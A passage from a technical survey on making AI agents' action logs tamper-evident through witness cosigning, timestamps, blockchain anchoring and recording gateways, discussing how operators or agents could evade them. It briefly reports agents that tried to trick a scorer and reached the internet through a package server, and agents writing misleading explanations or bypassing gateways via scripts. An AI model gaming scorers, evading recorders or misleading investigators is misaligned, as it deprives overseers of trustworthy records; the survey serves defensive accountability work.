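The reader needs only the public keys, so the check works offline and reveals nothing about what the reader is looking at. To get a false tree head accepted, someone who steals the log's key must also control enough witnesses, or submit the tree head to honest ones and risk discovery.

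Syta and colleagues designed CoSi to work with thousands of witnesses. Separate signatures become too bulky beyond a few hundred witnesses, so CoSi combines them into a single signature of about 100 bytes. In tests with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency log server required changing only 315 lines of code. Public witness groups are still small enough to use separate signatures.

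### What a witness stores, checks and signs

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a current specification, requires a witness to store only the public keys of the logs it supports and, for each log, the latest tree head that the witness has signed. The witness does not need a copy of the log.

To get a new tree head cosigned, the log's operator sends it to the witness with the size of the last one the witness signed and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then:

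1. checks that the new tree head has a valid signature from a log it supports;
2. checks that the stated old size matches its own record;
3. verifies the consistency proof or, if the size has not changed, checks that the top hash has not changed either;
4. saves the new tree head;
5. returns a cosignature with the current time.

Suppose a witness has signed the auditor's tree head for eight entries, with hash 90ee. If the shop then submits the customer's version, with hash 16f7, the witness refuses to sign it because the sizes match but the hashes differ. Adding a ninth entry to the customer's version would not help, because the shop could not prove that the longer log extended 90ee. The witness may keep the failed request, since it might be evidence of misconduct.

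A witness must check its record and save the new tree head in a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave the older tree head on record. The witness must also keep its record when it restarts. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, a guide to running a group of witnesses, warns that the software it describes stores the record only in memory by default. With that setting, a restarted witness treats every log as new and could sign an old tree head as if it were the first.

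*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, describes a reader checking for a quorum (a required number of cosignatures) before trusting an inclusion proof. The customer would start with a list of trusted witnesses and their keys. Given an entry, the customer would check the shop's signature on the tree head, confirm that the valid cosignatures from witnesses on the list meet the quorum, and only then check that the entry belongs to that tree.

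The time on each cosignature also matters, because the shop could show the customer a genuine tree head from before the deletion, which is consistent with the auditor's newer one. A witness that has signed the newer tree head will not sign the old one again, so the customer could reject the old one because its cosignatures are out of date.

The protocol does not yet fully ensure that a log's monitors see the same log as other readers. A note in the specification says that a log must not be able to separate monitors from other readers by splitting the tree or by showing monitors an outdated version. One suggestion is that monitors obtain more cosignatures than other readers, but the mechanism is still under discussion.

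### How many witnesses must sign

Readers rarely require every witness's signature, because a witness may be offline. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a tree head signed by any q of them. To show the auditor and the customer different versions of the log, the shop needs q signatures on each version, or 2q in total. With only n witnesses, at least 2q − n of them must sign both versions, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

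With five witnesses, the choice between three and four signatures makes a large difference:

| Signatures required | Least number of witnesses that sign both versions | Dishonest witnesses that readers can tolerate | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If a log has five witnesses, A to E, and readers require three signatures, A, B and C could sign the version shown to the auditor while C, D and E sign the one shown to the customer. Only C has to cheat by signing both, so readers are safe only if all five witnesses are honest. If readers require four signatures, A, B, C and D could sign one version and B, C, D and E the other, but B, C and D would all have to cheat.

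Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. If readers require signatures from four of five witnesses, two refusals stop them from accepting anything new. To withstand f dishonest witnesses, whether they refuse to sign or sign conflicting logs, the remaining n − f must be enough for a quorum, and the overlap between two quorums, 2q − n, must be larger than f. This is possible only if n is at least 3f + 1. Five witnesses can therefore withstand one dishonest member if readers require four signatures. Syta and colleagues cite the same formula from research on how computers reach agreement, and note that with more than 3,000 witnesses, as many as 1,000 could collude and still be unable to rewrite history.

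The calculation assumes that the auditor and the customer choose from the same five witnesses. If the auditor relies on A, B and C while the customer relies on D, E and F, the shop can send each group a different version of the log, and the split can succeed even if all six witnesses are honest.

### Public witnesses in 2026

Few public witnesses are ready for serious use, but Sigsum has some that are. Sigsum is a free software project for logging signed checksums, which people use to verify software releases. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first standard policy for production use, which lists the logs and witnesses that readers should trust. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN each run a log and a witness, and a third company, Tillitis, runs another witness. The encryption tool `age` uses the policy for its releases.

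Other organisations are still preparing their witnesses. In April 2026, Google ran witnesses for development and staging (the last stage of testing before production), but its production witness was not ready. In November 2026, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page listed a testing witness and a staging witness, but no launch date for a production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness and warns that users have a fair chance of encountering bugs. All three organisations run or have run Certificate Transparency logs.

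The IPng and Geomys witnesses take their lists of logs from witness-network.org, where an operator can apply to have a log witnessed. Google directs applicants to the same site. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from November 2024, describes an earlier network with logs for Go packages, Sigsum, Android software and firmware updates, among others. It reports that volunteers around the world were looking after 15 small devices built to act as witnesses, though Google's team backed all of them.

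An agent's log could use the same protocol, which is meant to support large numbers of rarely active logs. Frequent cosigning would be harder. IPng Networks limits its staging witness to 100 requests per second, so 500 agents that each made a tool call every five seconds would reach that limit if every call needed a new tree head. An operator can put many calls under one tree head, but the operator can still show people different versions of the newest entries until the witnesses sign.

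### NovaFabric's use of witnesses

NovaFabric, the recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili's paper describes, applies witness cosigning to agents. It stores each run as a "run capsule", a folder of model calls, tool calls and other records. It signs the capsule, obtains an outside timestamp and adds an entry to a Merkle log. Each organisation that uses a shared installation has its own log. Independent witnesses cosign each log's tree heads, so that its operator cannot show two auditors different histories.

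Each entry covers a whole run, so the witnesses cannot protect the record of the shop's deletion until NovaFabric has sealed the capsule, and they cannot protect it at all if the capsule never enters the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also states that NovaFabric's guarantees depend on the log's operator and the witnesses following their protocols. That is a surprisingly strong assumption, since witnesses are there to guard against an operator who doesn't follow the protocol.

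A later technical report, also by Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) and titled *NovaFabric*, labels witness cosigning "experimental", meaning it has been released but its interface, or the evidence that it works at scale, may change. The report gives the same label to consistency proofs, which witnesses need, and to forward-secure key replacement. It gives the stronger label "works today" to signing a capsule with a local key.

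The October report also describes a gap in checking capsules outside the original system. A capsule can carry its own inclusion proof, but its tree head is neither signed nor witnessed. Without another copy of the log or a trusted tree head, an auditor can confirm only that the proof is internally consistent. The shop could give the auditor and the customer different capsules, each with a proof that passes the check.

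Logs created before version 0.106 of NovaFabric have another weakness. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the software repeats the last one. This gives a log with entries a, b and c the same top hash as a log with entries a, b, c and c, so comparing top hashes would not reveal the difference. Current versions also check the number of entries, and they build the tree differently for new logs.

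Other designs for agents also rely on witnesses. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes publishing signed receipts in a witnessed log. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a prototype that checks cosignatures on a log of messages between agents. The same people administer the prototype's log and witness, though each has its own key. This is enough to test the software, and the paper leaves it to whoever deploys the system to make the witness independent of the log.

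### What witnesses cannot prevent

A witness checks how a log grows, not what it contains. The witness protocol sends it only hashes, so the shop can have a log witnessed without revealing customer data. But the witness also can't tell whether an entry is "Read orders" or "Delete orders", and will sign a log containing either. If the shop writes the false entry first and shows it to everyone, the witnesses' checks will still pass.

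In the example, the shop needs the insurer to believe that the agent deleted the table and the customer to believe that it did not. Witnesses force the shop to give both the same account, which the auditor, the customer and the hosting company can each compare with their own records.

The shop might avoid this by registering two logs under different names. Witnesses keep a separate record for each name, so honest witnesses could sign both. Readers therefore need a reliable way to learn which log belongs to the agent. Browsers have lists of accepted certificate logs, but a customer of an online shop would probably have to ask the shop which log is the agent's.

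Unavailable witnesses are another problem. If readers require four signatures out of five and two witnesses are offline, the log fails the check even if the shop is honest. Accepting three signatures that day would let the log pass, but a single dishonest witness could then make a split view possible. CoSi records which witnesses were missing, so each reader can decide whether enough signed.

A dishonest operator could also blame a witness outage for showing someone a tree head without cosignatures. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* service sends a test tree head to a witness and checks for a fresh, valid signature. Regular results from such a service could help a reader judge whether the outage happened.

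### Who chooses the witnesses

The more serious objection is that the operator may choose or pay the witnesses. In CoSi, the organisation that issues the statements also chooses the witnesses. The shop could appoint its own subsidiaries, or five firms that depend on it for business. It could also run all five witnesses itself, because a valid cosignature shows only that somebody used a particular key. The overlap rule would then not protect readers, however many signatures they required.

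Even well-intentioned groups can be less independent than they look. Rudberg, writing on Glasklar Teknik's website, acknowledges that the three companies behind Sigsum's witnesses share a parent company. Geomys runs its staging witness in the same process as its own staging certificate logs, so a fault or break-in could affect both. Witnesses with separate owners may also share software. IPng Networks, for example, uses a witness program that Google's team developed, and a bug in it could affect every witness that runs it.

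Readers can assess whether witnesses are independent and make independence a condition of accepting a log. An outsider can investigate who owns a witness, where it is hosted and what software it runs, and Sigsum publishes its list of witnesses so that anyone can do so. Rudberg expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. A draft standard published through the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator. CoSi's acceptance rules can also take account of groups, so a reader could count several witnesses with the same owner as one.

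Certificate Transparency provides a precedent. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) explains that a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs signed promises from two distinct log operators. The website presenting the certificate cannot waive this rule. A similar rule for witnesses would need to consider who owns each company as well as its name, or Sigsum's three related companies would count as three independent witnesses.

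Mozilla can enforce its policy because its browser can reject a certificate. An agent's operator would face similar pressure only from someone who can refuse it something it wants, such as an insurer deciding whether to pay a claim. The insurer would have to specify which witnesses it accepts before the agent starts work, because witnesses who join after a deletion can only confirm that the log has not changed since they first saw it.

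## Timestamps and blockchains as outside proof

An operator can also send a hash of its log to a service that certifies the time, or publish the hash on a ledger it cannot rewrite. This is called anchoring, and it commits the operator to what the log contained at that moment. Suppose the shop's agent deletes the orders table at 10:02 and the shop anchors the log's top hash at 10:10. If the shop changes the entry to "Read orders" at 10:20, the altered log's hash won't match the anchored one. But if the shop doesn't anchor the log until 10:30, it can anchor the false version.

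### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Such a service could read the documents, would need a lot of storage and might lose a copy. Clients can avoid these problems by sending only a hash, which the service signs together with the time. But a dishonest service could still sign a false time for a client who paid it to.

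Their first solution makes each certificate depend on the one before. When client number IDₙ submits the hash yₙ at time tₙ, the service signs the certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where the link is Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, hash(Lₙ₋₁)). After the next request arrives, the service tells the client who made it. Anyone who doubts the certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that it contains yₙ, and continue along the chain for as long as they like.

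Suppose the shop bribes the service at 10:30 to date a false log at 10:05. Other clients already hold the certificates that the service issued just after 10:05, and the shop's hash did not go into any of them. The service can't give a document a future date either, because it would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. The remaining fraud is to invent a chain of certificates so long that the challenger gives up checking it.

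The second solution needs no central service. A pseudorandom calculation on the document's hash picks the k other clients who must sign it. A forger has to keep trying different documents until the calculation picks only accomplices. If half of all clients are dishonest and 100 must sign, this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on average.

In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta combine many clients' hashes in a Merkle tree and suggest printing the top hash in a newspaper, since libraries keep old copies. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its hashes in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). Bayer and colleagues also imagine a company that links its own accounting records and sends out only a summary hash for each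 period. Recent designs for agents work in much the same way.

A timestamp can outlast the cryptography behind it if the owner renews it before the old method becomes insecure. To do this, the owner uses a better method to timestamp the document and its old certificate together. The 1991 paper had suggested renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this because somebody who learned to find hash collisions could substitute another document that matched the old certificate. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make renewal a practical concern.

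A timestamp normally shows only that a document existed by the stated time. Haber and Stornetta point out that its author could have written it long before.

### Timestamp authorities

The internet standard RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), relies on a single trusted service. The client sends a hash of a document to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never receives the document, and the token must not identify the client.

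This is good for privacy, but it means the authority cannot prevent a split view. At 10:10 the shop could obtain genuine tokens for two logs, one containing "Delete orders" and the other "Read orders", then decide later which to show. Unlike a witness, a timestamp authority doesn't compare a client's submissions.

Tokens can also be too imprecise to show which of two events came first. If an authority's times are accurate to within one second, a reader can be sure which of two tokens came first only when their times differ by more than two seconds, unless the authority guarantees the order separately. A person's approval and an agent's next command could easily be less than two seconds apart.

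If somebody steals the authority's signing key, readers can no longer trust any token signed with it, including old ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues and that clients get a second token from a different authority. They also allow an organisation to run its own authority for internal use, but an authority run by the shop would give its customers no outside proof.

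NovaFabric gets an RFC 3161 timestamp for each run so that the date does not depend on the agent machine's clock. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists the timestamp authority and whoever holds the operator's signing key among the parties a reader must trust.

### A cloud provider's signed digests

An operator that rents cloud services may already have a log that it cannot forge. CloudTrail, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), records calls that a customer's account makes to AWS services. It could record an agent deleting an entire database through AWS, but it would not normally record a `DROP TABLE` command sent directly to the database.

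Every hour, AWS lists the hashes of the latest log files in a "digest" file and signs it with a key the customer does not have (*Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*). Each digest contains the signature of the one before. AWS puts the digests in the customer's own storage, so the customer could delete one, but this would break the chain of signatures. AWS delivers a digest even after an hour with no activity (*CloudTrail digest file structure*), so a missing digest is a warning sign.

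The shop can still turn the feature off. In AWS's example, a customer disables it for eight days. AWS produces no digests for the log files from that period and starts a new chain when the customer enables the feature again. Service disruptions and mistakes in the customer's storage settings can also delay digests or prevent their delivery. AWS's checking tool reports the period it cannot validate, but an auditor has to find out why the digest is missing.

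According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, the signature of the newest digest is in the stored file's metadata. An auditor who works from copies must therefore save that signature separately, together with public keys from AWS.

The reader has to trust AWS, which writes the log, signs the digests and supplies the keys for checking them. That may be reasonable in a dispute between the shop and its insurer, but it would be much less reasonable if the shop blamed AWS for losing the table.

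### Public blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules. The software project OpenTimestamps uses the Bitcoin blockchain to timestamp hashes without a trusted authority. Its developer, Todd, explains that it can combine any number of timestamps in one Bitcoin transaction, which makes each almost free. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* describes free servers that submit the hashes, though anyone can submit their own by paying the transaction fee.

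After publishing a hash of its log on a blockchain, the shop can still publish a hash of a second, conflicting log. *Catena*, by Tomescu and Devadas, addresses this by making the log a chain of Bitcoin transactions. To continue the log in two directions, the shop would have to spend the same transaction output twice, which Bitcoin is designed to prevent. An attacker would need a large share of the network's computing power to get around this.

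*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes anchoring hashes of agents' messages, approvals and tool calls on a blockchain. Brömme reports no experiments, but notes that an anchor proves only that the hash existed by the time the blockchain accepted and finalised it, which may be well after the event. If several agents submit hashes at once, fees and network delays can change their order, so the log needs its own sequence numbers. A compromised logger could also discard a real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

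| Method | Whom the reader must trust | How a false date could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Linked certificates | Other clients, some of whom must keep their certificates | The service invents a chain longer than anyone will check |
| Hash in a newspaper | The libraries and readers who keep copies | Somebody replaces the copies in many places |
| RFC 3161 token | The timestamp authority | The authority lies or loses control of its key |
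| CloudTrail digest | AWS | AWS signs a false digest |
| Public blockchain | Enough of the participants who maintain it | Enough of them collude to replace its history |

### How Agent Flight Recorder works

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a logger that anchors agents' actions on a blockchain. It records each action in eight fields:

| Field | Contents | Example for the shop's deletion |
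|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | A database call with `DROP TABLE orders` |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their verdicts and their version | A rule on destructive commands, which allowed the call |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, what they were shown and when | The employee's name, the request and the time |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The command as sent to the database |
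| Effects | The result or error, and what changed | The table no longer exists |
| Context provenance | The documents and tool outputs used, and whether the system was for testing or live use | The list of tables, and the live database |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, tools and add-ons | The hash of the database tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent assigned the task, and with what authority | Empty, because no other agent was involved |

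Recording intent and execution separately could show that the command changed between the model's request and the database. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Without the reasoning, investigators lose valuable evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning revealed that many of them wanted to trick the scorer.

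The recorder processes each event as follows:

1. It converts the event to a standard sequence of bytes, so that the same event always produces the same hash.
2. It stores the full event separately and creates a short record containing the event's hash, a sequence number, the time, the tool's name and the hash of the previous record.
3. When it has a full batch of records, such as 100, it builds a Merkle tree with top hash Mₜ.
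4. It links the batch to the previous one by computing Rₜ = hash(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁).
5. It sends Rₜ, with a reference to the previous batch, to a small program on a blockchain, known as a smart contract. The contract stores both with the sender's address, the batch number and the time.

To check the entry for the deletion, an auditor hashes the full event and compares the result with the short record. The auditor then uses an inclusion proof to compute Rₜ and looks for the same value on the blockchain. If somebody removed a whole batch, the next batch's reference would point to a missing value.

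### What the tampering test measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues used scripts to alter a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Eight were spread through the log and two were its last two events. For the fork test, they made a second version of the log that diverged from the first at each position. The table shows how often the checker detected each change.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and blockchain |
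|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Plain logs without a hash chain revealed none of the changes, and no configuration raised a false alarm.

The 90% detection rate depends on the positions the researchers chose, so it does not generalize. The chain missed only the last event, which is the weak point of any hash chain. It would have missed almost none if the researchers had chosen positions at random from the 10,000, but an intruder is most likely to target the newest entries.

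Batching exposed the change to the last event because the batch's hashes already covered that event. The log's 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last batch was complete. An event in an unfinished batch would not have had this protection. The test also left the batch's original hashes in place for comparison. An operator could replace those too, and without an outside commitment the rewritten log would pass.

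The checker caught the forks because it compared the second version with the first version's hashes, which were already on the blockchain. This result was mathematically expected, so it mainly confirms that the software works. The changes came from a fixed script, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the system.

The researchers also planted failures in synthetic logs and compared searches by field with text searches of a plain log. A text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while the search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the queries themselves for failures they had planted, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller benefit.

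### Costs and the compromise window

With every layer switched on, recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as overhead. Ordinary JSON logging took about 20 microseconds and used 272 bytes, so the extra layers added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, mostly because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. The 30-millisecond figure excludes the time needed to send the transaction.

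These measurements used synthetic workloads. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, which contained only 38 events in total and no approvals or delegated tasks. The full system added about 14 microseconds per event in that test. Neither delay would noticeably slow an agent.

Anchoring on a blockchain costs more, and the cost depends on batch size. Larger batches need fewer transactions but lengthen the compromise window, the time between the last outside commitment and a compromise. Entries written in that window remain exposed to tampering. The table gives the projected cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second.

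| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on a secondary chain | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 | $13,770 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 500 | About 8 minutes | $0.46 | $1,377 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The secondary chain is a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed for 100 transactions on a test network. They then estimated the price from assumed fees and an exchange rate of $2,500 per ether, Ethereum's currency, so real costs will vary with both.

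They say a window of less than a minute is practical at $2.30, but their own figures give a 100-second window for that price. At one event per second, a 50-second window costs $4.59, which is still cheap.

A slower agent also takes longer to fill a batch. If the shop's agent makes one tool call every five seconds, 100 calls take more than eight minutes. An agent that lists the tables, deletes one and reports that it has finished won't fill a batch of ten, so the deletion might not be anchored until the next task unless the recorder closes the batch early. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact actions immediately and routine ones in periodic batches. This would shorten the wait for a deletion, provided the software classifies it as high-impact.

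While entries wait for an anchor, forward-secure keys can protect them from an intruder, but not from a dishonest operator.

### Whether the parties need an agreement in advance

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options: no anchor, signed digests, transparency logs, timestamp authorities and blockchains. They argue that only a blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without first agreeing on an intermediary. For example, a shop and the company that hosts its database may never have agreed on a timestamp authority, but either can read a public blockchain.

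But readers still need to know which contract and which sender's address belong to the shop's agent. According to the paper, the operator should publish these separately, for example in a signed statement. A dishonest shop could anchor two logs under different addresses, just as it could register two with witnesses. The fork test did not cover this, because the checker was told in advance whose hashes to use.

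If one address submits two values for the same batch number, the paper treats the earlier one as authoritative and the later one as evidence of misconduct. This rule works if the honest value comes first. If an intruder stole the recorder's key and anchored a false batch before the real one, the rule would treat the real batch as evidence of misconduct.

Readers also need the log itself. The blockchain stores only hashes, so the shop must supply the event, the inclusion proof and, if the event is encrypted, the key. If the shop loses or withholds these, the anchor shows only that the shop committed to something. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both requirements. They claim only that a blockchain removes the need to agree on where to put the commitments, and that preserving and disclosing the evidence still requires a separate arrangement.

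Even the narrower claim probably overstates the difference from a timestamp authority. After an accident, an insurer can decide to trust the authority the shop used, just as it can decide to trust a particular blockchain. The blockchain's advantage is that no single company can issue a false date. The paper did not test its system against timestamp authorities or signed digests, so it provides no evidence on whether that advantage is worth the extra cost and complexity.

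### Late and missing commitments

In Agent Flight Recorder, the agent keeps working when the blockchain is unavailable, and the compromise window grows until the connection returns. Many secondary chains rely on a single operator to accept transactions, and that operator could fail or refuse a transaction. Users can often bypass the operator by submitting it through the main chain. Hashes already anchored remain valid in the meantime.

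A deliberate delay is harder to deal with. The shop could hold back each batch until it knew whether anything had gone wrong, then anchor the uneventful batches unchanged and rewrite the others before anchoring them. Every batch would still have a valid hash and a correct reference to the previous batch. The only sign would be the late dates, which the shop could blame on a network fault.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outsider monitor how regularly the anchors appear. This is difficult when batches close after a fixed number of events, because a missing anchor could mean either that the shop is withholding a batch or that the agent has been idle. CloudTrail avoids this ambiguity by delivering a digest every hour, even if it is empty. An insurer that wanted the same assurance from the shop would have to agree on a schedule before the agent started work, and someone would have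 to watch for late anchors.

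## Actions that never reach the log

A schedule for anchors can reveal a missing batch, but not an action that the shop left out of a batch. If the harness never records the command that deleted the orders table, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain and the log's hashes are still valid, even though the record is incomplete. The designs covered so far don't solve this, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of Agent Flight Recorder.

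### What sequence numbers can show

Syslog is a widely used standard for sending log messages from computers to a central collector. The internet standard *Signed Syslog Messages* (RFC 5848; Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) adds numbers and signatures to it. The sender numbers its messages and periodically sends a signed block containing the hashes of up to 99 of them, in order, and the number of the first. If the collector has a signed hash for message 42 but no message 42, a reviewer knows that the sender produced the message and that it went missing later. The blocks are numbered separately, so a reviewer can also detect a lost block once a later one arrives.

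The table shows how this would work for the shop's agent.

| Message number | Deletion lost on the way | Deletion never submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | "List tables." | "List tables." |
| 42 | Signed hash, but no message | "Report finished." |
| 43 | "Report finished." | Not yet used |
| What the reviewer finds | A gap at 42 | An unbroken sequence |

The logger assigns a number to an event only when it receives it, so an action that nobody submits leaves no gap in the sequence. An operator that holds the signing key can also renumber the messages and sign them again.

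Numbering entries does not solve the truncation problem either. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test in which the checker detected altered entries in a signed log of agents' requests, but not entries deleted from the end.

Restarts are another weakness of signed syslog. After a restart, message numbers go back to 1, and a separate session number is supposed to increase so that reviewers can tell the sessions apart. Some devices cannot save the session number and always send 0. Kelsey and colleagues warn that frequent restarts can make it impossible to verify the order of messages.

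### Why a second record is necessary

An investigator needs a record from another source to find an action that nobody submitted to the log. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a firm says that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The agent's log has valid signatures and a valid hash chain, and it contains three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four.

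Only the gateway's record revealed the extra email, and that record does not prove that the agent broke the rule. The agent might have sent the email by a route that bypassed the log, the log might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the same account. The paper therefore classes the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

The paper recommends comparing the two records in both directions. Checking each gateway entry against the agent's log can reveal omissions, and checking each log entry against the gateway's record can reveal emails that the agent logged but never sent. Financial auditors do something similar when they trace confirmations from third parties into a company's books. A signed receipt from the recipient of an action could serve the same purpose.

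The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent harness. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for investigating groups of agents. It also argues for keeping a record outside the agents' influence, because the usual record is "produced by the suspects". An agent that expects an investigation can write misleading explanations, or route its influence through other agents that look harmless. Securing the stored log doesn't help if the agent controlled what went into it.

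The architecture of Sardianos and colleagues places recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. The recorders are not AI agents and take no instructions from the material they record. Each recorder numbers its entries separately for every channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. Sardianos and colleagues concede that one organisation's records are not enough to defeat a dishonest party that controls some of the recorders. Other organisations' records might reveal an inconsistency.

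### The argument for a single gateway

Comparing records detects omissions after the event. A more ambitious approach is to make an unrecorded action impossible. The argument for it is as follows:

1. Every consequential action passes through one gateway.
2. The gateway records each action before permitting it.
3. The record leaves the operator's reach before the action takes effect.
4. Therefore, no consequential action goes unrecorded, and the operator cannot later remove the record.

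The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each is difficult to meet in practice.

### Ways around the gateway

Suppose the gateway is in the harness, where it receives the agent's tool calls. If the shop's agent runs a script with its shell tool, the gateway records the command that starts the script. The script can then open its own connection to the database, and the gateway does not record what the script does there.

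*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes designs that put the checkpoint at the edge of the network instead, on the reasoning that most changes an agent can make ultimately require an outbound request. A network checkpoint would catch the script's connection to a database on another server, but not a deletion on the agent's own machine.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a defence for coding agents that covers both. Before the kernel opens a file, starts a program or uses the network for the agent, it passes the request to a checking program. Network traffic also goes through a proxy that can decrypt web requests and read them in full. For other kinds of raw connection, the AI model that judges the request receives only the destination and port number.

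Many databases use such connections. A log with the same information would show that the agent contacted the orders database, but might not show that it deleted a table. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes another system that records system calls in the kernel, for agents on supercomputers. Kernel recording makes it harder for a script to avoid the log, but the record may still not show what the action meant.

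An agent can also reach the internet through a permitted service, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did through the package server. A gateway that recorded only direct connections to the internet would have missed their traffic.

A subordinate agent's actions can also go unrecorded. If the shop's agent delegates the clean-up to an agent on another machine, the first agent's gateway may record only the delegation. The second agent needs a gateway as well, and an investigator needs a way to connect the two records.

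Outside services can also act later on an agent's behalf. The agent might ask the company hosting the database to delete old tables every night. The gateway would record one request, but the deletions would happen on the hosting company's servers, perhaps long after the agent had finished. Only that company could record each deletion as it happened.

Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that their recorders miss anything that does not pass through them, and that an action on an unrecorded channel leaves no gap in the numbering. They propose that the operator publish a signed list of recorded channels and known unrecorded ones before the agents start work. An investigator could use the list to see where the log might be incomplete, but it would omit any channel the operator overlooked or chose to hide.

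Nian and colleagues provide some evidence that existing agents are far from having a dependable gateway. They ran an automated scanner on the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model, which can let an agent run commands that the tools' designers did not intend.

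These findings concern security problems, not missing log entries. Nian and colleagues treat them as indirect evidence, arguing that a tool with unchecked inputs cannot produce a trustworthy record of its actions. They built the scanner themselves and did not examine commercial agents.

### Recording before permission

Nian and colleagues also tested whether a gateway can check and record actions without slowing agents down. Their software, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. It produces signed, hash-chained records.

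Aegis supports 14 software frameworks for building agents. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that the researchers selected, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would be unlikely to notice the delay.

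The measured steps were extracting the call's contents, sending them to Aegis and back, classifying the call and checking the rules. The list does not mention waiting for the record to reach permanent storage. A record held only in memory can be lost if the machine crashes just after the agent deletes a table.

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) presents a gateway for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex that returns permission only after it has written the action and the decision to disk and confirmed that the write has finished. In Zhou's tests, this added a median of about 85 milliseconds per call. That figure includes loading and checking the rules, and the tests ran on different equipment from those of Aegis, so writing to disk doesn't account for all of the difference between the two systems. For an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds, 85 milliseconds is less than 2% of the interval.

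Zhou also tested the gateway with the real Claude Code and Codex programs, using a script instead of a language model to choose the tool calls. In all eight cases, which covered shell commands and file changes, the programs followed the gateway's decision. The tests show that the connection works for those calls, but not that it would stop an agent trying to avoid the gateway. The check also runs only if the software finds a set of rules, and actions go ahead unchecked if it doesn't.

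A record made before an action shows that the gateway permitted it, not that it happened. In one of Zhou's tests, Codex changed a file but sent no notification afterwards, so the log contained the permission but no result. Recording the outcome requires a second entry, and writing that entry can fail too. The gateway described in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) does not run an action if it cannot write the first record. If it cannot write the second, it reports the failure, but by then it cannot undo the action.

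### Getting the record away from the operator

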